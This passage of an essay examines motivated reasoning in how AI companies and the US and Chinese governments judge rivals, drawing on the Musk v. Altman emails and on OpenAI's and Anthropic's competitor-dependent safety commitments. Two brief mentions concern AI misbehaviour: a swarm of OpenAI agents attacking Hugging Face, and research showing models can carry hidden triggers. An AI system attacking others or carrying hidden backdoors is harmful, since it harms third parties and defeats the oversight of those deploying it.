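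The reactions to R1 are more suggestive of motivated reasoning. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which America had barred from China. Jin and colleagues say that V3 and R1 relied on the H800, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier American rules. Others pointed to distillation. These explanations attribute a rival's success to cheating, and they resemble the excuses that trivia players made for an opponent's perfect score. Still, distillation and smuggling do happen, so someone with no pride at stake would have raised them too.

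Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote days after the panic that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that falling costs made such a result unsurprising. In 2026, the Commerce Department estimated a similar lag for a later DeepSeek model. Amodei's estimate was accurate, and it also served his interest. In the same essay, he argued for chip controls and wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". A Chinese breakthrough would have made those controls look useless, but a cheap model that arrived on schedule did not.

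### Chinese views of American intentions

If everyone has these biases, we should expect Chinese officials to misjudge America too. In the new five-year plan, they write that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and that rivalry between major countries is more intense than ever. They also call for better preparation for worst-case scenarios. President Xi Jinping was blunter in March 2023, when he accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China.

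American officials have usually described the chip controls as narrow measures to protect national security. But in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Even an unbiased Chinese analyst could read this as a plan to hold China back. The claim of "all-round" suppression is harder to defend, since the two countries still trade on a huge scale. Sullivan may have wrongly assumed that a rival would understand his limited aims, a mistake Jervis saw in Acheson.

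Washington's concessions haven't reassured Beijing much either. When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling a weaker chip, the H20, in July 2025, Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it. Their response resembles reactive devaluation, except that the opponent had announced a self-interested motive. Lohn adds that the Party may fear being cut off in a crisis, or American models with hidden triggers, and he cites research showing that developers could plant such triggers.

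Chinese companies also have a stake in how Beijing judges American intentions. Huawei, which makes AI chips, gains if Beijing believes that America will cut off chip supplies, while developers who want Nvidia's chips gain if Beijing doesn't believe this. Chinese chipmakers' interests may therefore lead them to overstate the American threat, as the US Air Force's interests could have led it to overstate Soviet missile numbers. Outsiders have few private Chinese documents to test this against.

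Motivated reasoning can also produce complacency. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) describes an American think tank's event in spring 2025 at which Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon asked why America's AI lead had not alarmed China more. He said that if he were Xi and had listened to the American laboratories, he would find the lead "nearly intolerable". The most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders don't believe what the laboratories say about AGI. They may have good reasons, but doubt is also comfortable for a country short of chips. If AGI is close and decisive, their plan to spread AI through factories and hospitals is wrong, and admitting this would mean admitting that they are losing.

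### Two predictions and what remains unknown

The evidence fits fairly well with the prediction that people distort a rival's intentions more than its measurable capabilities. Estimates of the gap between models range from four to eight months, while descriptions of China's aims range from a determined race to no race at all. But people would disagree more about aims even if everyone were honest, because aims are harder to observe. Anthropic and Nvidia's disagreement over how well China can make chips, described in the previous section, is a clearer exception, since each company's view suited its business. Their disagreement is partly about the future, though, and predicting what a factory will produce leaves more room for argument than testing a finished model.

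The evidence is weaker for the prediction that people underrate threats when taking them seriously would be expensive or hurt their pride. Americans underestimated Chinese models before 2025, but those with the most pride at stake were not clearly more mistaken than others. Beijing's calm about AGI fits the prediction better, but it will prove a misjudgement only if AGI is as near and as important as American companies claim.

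It is not known what China would do if America slowed down. Beijing wrote all the plans described here while American companies were speeding up, so none of them shows how it would respond to restraint. Talks between the two governments have not yet settled the question either. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would set up a protocol on AI safety. He thought this was possible only because America was ahead. Agreeing to talk reveals little about China's intentions, because it loses little by doing so whatever it intends. It would reveal more by letting foreign inspectors check how it uses its largest data centres, especially if it offered this before catching up.

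## How AI companies judge one another

A lawsuit has made public some of what OpenAI's founders told one another about their main rival. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, left its board in 2018, and sued in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman had deceived him about its purpose. Both sides have since released old emails, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them.

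### What OpenAI's founders believed about DeepMind

The rival was DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014 and Demis Hassabis still runs. The table lists some of the founders' beliefs about DeepMind and one about China, along with the evidence each writer gave and what he wanted to do.

| Writer and date | Belief | Evidence in the email | What it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2015 | somebody will build advanced AI, and it should not be Google | none | starting a new laboratory |
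| Altman, December 2015 | DeepMind will try to "kill" OpenAI | word of counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits | raises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year |
| Musk, February 2016 | DeepMind has a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" | none for the philosophy | higher pay offers |
| Musk, July 2017 | China will do whatever it takes to get OpenAI's work | a news article on Beijing's AI plan | changing OpenAI's course |
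| Musk, December 2018 | OpenAI has no chance of mattering beside Google without drastic change | a news article | raising billions of dollars a year |

OpenAI's founders knew a lot about what Google could do. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had estimates of how many AI chips each of Google's laboratories used. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Microsoft's chief executive later testified that Google had been far ahead in machine learning in about 2015. But the published emails contain no evidence that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, had any ambition to rule.

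DeepMind said publicly that it meant to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Its founders had asked for an ethics board when Google bought the company, though Google did not name the members. Somebody worried about concentrated power could read the slogan as a plan for one company to run the world. But OpenAI also meant to build general AI first and then do good with it. In June 2015, Altman described its mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals.

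A company's stated aims are weak evidence of its intentions, as OpenAI's example shows. In January 2016, weeks after the launch, Sutskever told his colleagues that they could stop sharing their science as AI came closer, although sharing everything would help recruitment until then. A DeepMind researcher who took OpenAI's name literally would have been misled. The founders may also have had reasons for distrust that they never wrote down, since Musk had invested in DeepMind and Sutskever had worked at Google.

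OpenAI's founders judged the same conduct differently depending on who did it. OpenAI was hiring researchers away from Google, and Greg Brockman, one of the founders, expected Google to "fight" for one of those researchers. When DeepMind tried to win researchers back, Altman thought it was planning "to go to war". An ordinary employer losing staff to a new competitor would have done much the same as DeepMind.

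The China email is the clearest case of people wanting something before they held the belief that supported it. On 13 July 2017, Brockman reported that he, Sutskever and Musk thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. Eight days later, Musk shared the article about Beijing's plan and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely, and proposed a for-profit company from 2018 and a government project later. China's plan may well have worried them, but it cannot have been what first made them want a company.

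### One chart, three readers

On 31 January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, far more than anybody else. Karpathy warned that this was an imperfect measure, because some companies care less about publishing. Forty-two minutes later, Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's other leaders and told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

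Brockman replied that night that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers, but he expected it to have the best ratio of accepted papers to people submitting them. He considered OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota and DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess and Go, the two major demonstrations of the past five years. He concluded that OpenAI should expand. Karpathy advised attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose revenue could pay for the research. Musk, who ran Tesla, said that was OpenAI's only hope of matching Google.

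Each of them recommended the remedy that would have enlarged his own organisation. As with the sales executives, this could be explained by self-interest or by familiarity with their own work. Musk's pessimism was at least consistent with what he wrote in 2016, that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be a sensible precaution, but it is a poor guide to what to believe. No one found out whether Musk's December 2018 forecast was right, because by March 2019 Altman was discussing an investment of several billion dollars.

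In a September 2017 letter, however, Sutskever and Brockman applied their fear of a rival to their own side. Musk was negotiating for control of the planned company. They reminded him that they all feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said that they should therefore not build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also admitted that they hadn't pressed him about control earlier because they were thinking of financial returns in two or three years. People rarely report their own motivated reasoning so soon after it happens. Musk answered within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

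Because the emails were private, the founders are less likely to have been putting on a show of alarm about DeepMind. They sounded more alarmed in private than in public, where Brockman wanted OpenAI to look neutral. But Altman and Musk also had reasons to exaggerate in private, since Altman wanted Musk's money and Musk wanted the people he was writing to to work harder.

The litigants also chose what to release. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI answered Musk's lawsuit by publishing emails showing he had endorsed its fundraising. In its version of the December 2018 email, OpenAI blacked out the name of the person who Musk thought held humanity's future in his hands. Court papers later showed that it was Hassabis. The dispute was about promises the founders had made to each other, so neither side had much reason to look for emails that were fair to DeepMind. Some of the discussion was never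 written down. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to both Musk and OpenAI, told Musk there was little chance of a good future unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could, and suggested talking by phone.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A belief about a rival matters more once a company writes it into its safety rules, as OpenAI did in its charter of April 2018. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. OpenAI would have to judge which projects were value-aligned, and its founders had already told each other that the leading one might produce a dictator. So the promise was least likely to apply to the leading project, even though that project would probably be the first to come close to AGI.

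OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's plan for handling AI that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI revised the framework that April, it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, it would "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

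The trigger is at least a release, which outsiders can observe, and OpenAI would break the clause by using it secretly. But OpenAI itself would do the confirming and assessing. Whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" depends partly on the rival's internal monitoring and security, which OpenAI can't see.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy set out which protections each level of capability would require, and committed the company to pausing development if it lacked them, whatever its rivals did. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked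 likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced the pledge with narrower promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The table lists these promises beside OpenAI's.

| Promise | What the company has to conclude about rivals | What follows |
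|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | a project that shares its values is close to AGI | stop competing and help |
| OpenAI, 2025 | one has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | may loosen its own requirements |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "clear evidence" that none will soon have such a model | delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "strong evidence" that all those with such models, or about to have them, can show that the risk is contained | delay until it matches them |

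Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know whether a condition holds, and will have to use its best judgement. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the judgement calls on how to apply the policy. Outside reviewers comment on some of Anthropic's risk reports. A yearly outside review also checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not the substance of its decisions.

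The standard of evidence also depends on whether a conclusion would let a company continue or require it to pause. Anthropic gave up its pledge because reckless competition looked likely, though it had not happened. It would be bound again only if it had clear or strong evidence that rivals were behind or safe. If there are five competitors, and Anthropic thinks each has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that all five are safe is only 33 per cent. Anthropic would then not have to delay, even though it thinks each competitor is probably safe. An honest company might still write the rule this way, because pausing by mistake could let a careless rival take the lead, but so would a company that wanted to keep going.

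Like the players in the corruption game who could take more, anyone at Anthropic who wants to release a model has a motive to believe that rivals are fast and careless. They may also be right, and there is some evidence for this in OpenAI's clause, which said in advance that OpenAI might loosen its rules if a competitor did. Each company's conditions make the other's fears more reasonable. Anthropic hopes instead that developers will show one another that they are being careful, and so keep each other bound by their rules. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix on competitors.

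### The calls to slow down

Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic favoured a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries agreed to stop "under the same conditions". On 12 September its chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he pointed to an attack in July by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

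Dario Amodei proposed three steps: every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, laboratories in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) records that Musk and Hassabis also backed Amodei.

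On a charitable reading, this is strong evidence against self-serving belief. For years a rival's speed had been the reason to hurry, but now the heads of four competing companies were asking for limits on their own products. Anthropic was inviting outsiders to report on its failures before any rival had agreed to do the same. Amodei had also changed his mind after an event that alarmed people with no commercial stake in AI.

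Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race helps whoever is in front. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that rules Anthropic can afford would stifle new companies. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Amodei wanted America to slow down while widening its lead over China through chip controls, which Anthropic had long requested. He still wrote that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers, so he was still arguing from the threat of a rival, though a more distant one.

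Self-interest explains Amodei's position fairly easily, but one weakness of this explanation is that it would also fit the opposite position. If he had opposed a slowdown, critics would have said that he was protecting his sales. Musk's company was behind, so one could say that he agreed because a pause would hold the leaders back, or that self-interest should have led him to refuse because a pause would keep him behind. The sacrifices a position requires are better evidence of motive, and agreeing in public with a popular proposal requires little sacrifice.

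By that standard, Altman's pledge looks weak so far. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but found that the assessors' access was nothing like an employee's. The projects are short pilots, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. METR, one of the four, got a narrower task than it had proposed. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. They had a grievance, but they also knew the company from the inside. In OpenAI's defense, it has real secrets to protect, and the pilots may grow.

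Anthropic's promise needs the same scrutiny. The American Conservative reports that the company hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Anthropic is spending heavily on the commitment, and the evaluator has a strong financial incentive to stay on good terms with it. In November, Amodei (2026) followed up in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with principles for legislation and an account of what Anthropic had done voluntarily.

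Anthropic's promises to delay depend on facts about its rivals that it admits it often won't have. Independent evaluators embedded in every laboratory could supply some of those facts, as well as show good faith. If OpenAI limits its evaluators to narrow questions, Anthropic will find it harder to obtain "strong evidence" that OpenAI is safe, and it will be easier for Anthropic to proceed without delaying.

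### Two predictions on a small sample

The first prediction was that people would describe threats in ways that suited their interests. The emails mostly fit this. Fear of DeepMind or China supported the case for higher pay, more money and a new corporate structure, and three men each drew a different lesson from the same chart, in each case one that suited his interests. Two cases fit less well. Altman worried about Google before he had a laboratory to fund, although he proposed one in the same email, and Sutskever and Brockman used the fear of a dictator to argue against their own funder. The statements of September 2026 are weak evidence either way until the companies have given something up.

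Brockman and Musk offer some support for the prediction that people examine unwelcome evidence more closely. Brockman found fault with a chart that made OpenAI look weak, while Musk ignored the same fault when the chart suited him. Karpathy is the exception, because he pointed out the flaw in evidence that favoured the plan he went on to recommend. The different standards of proof in Anthropic's policy also fit the prediction, though a cautious lawyer might have drafted them without any wish to continue.

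This evidence comes from the emails of about half a dozen people at one company, which a lawsuit made public, and from the published promises of two companies. DeepMind was not a party to the lawsuit, and its emails about OpenAI from those years would be the best check. Its researchers had their own motives for thinking OpenAI reckless, because they were losing colleagues to a new competitor and had budgets to defend at Google.
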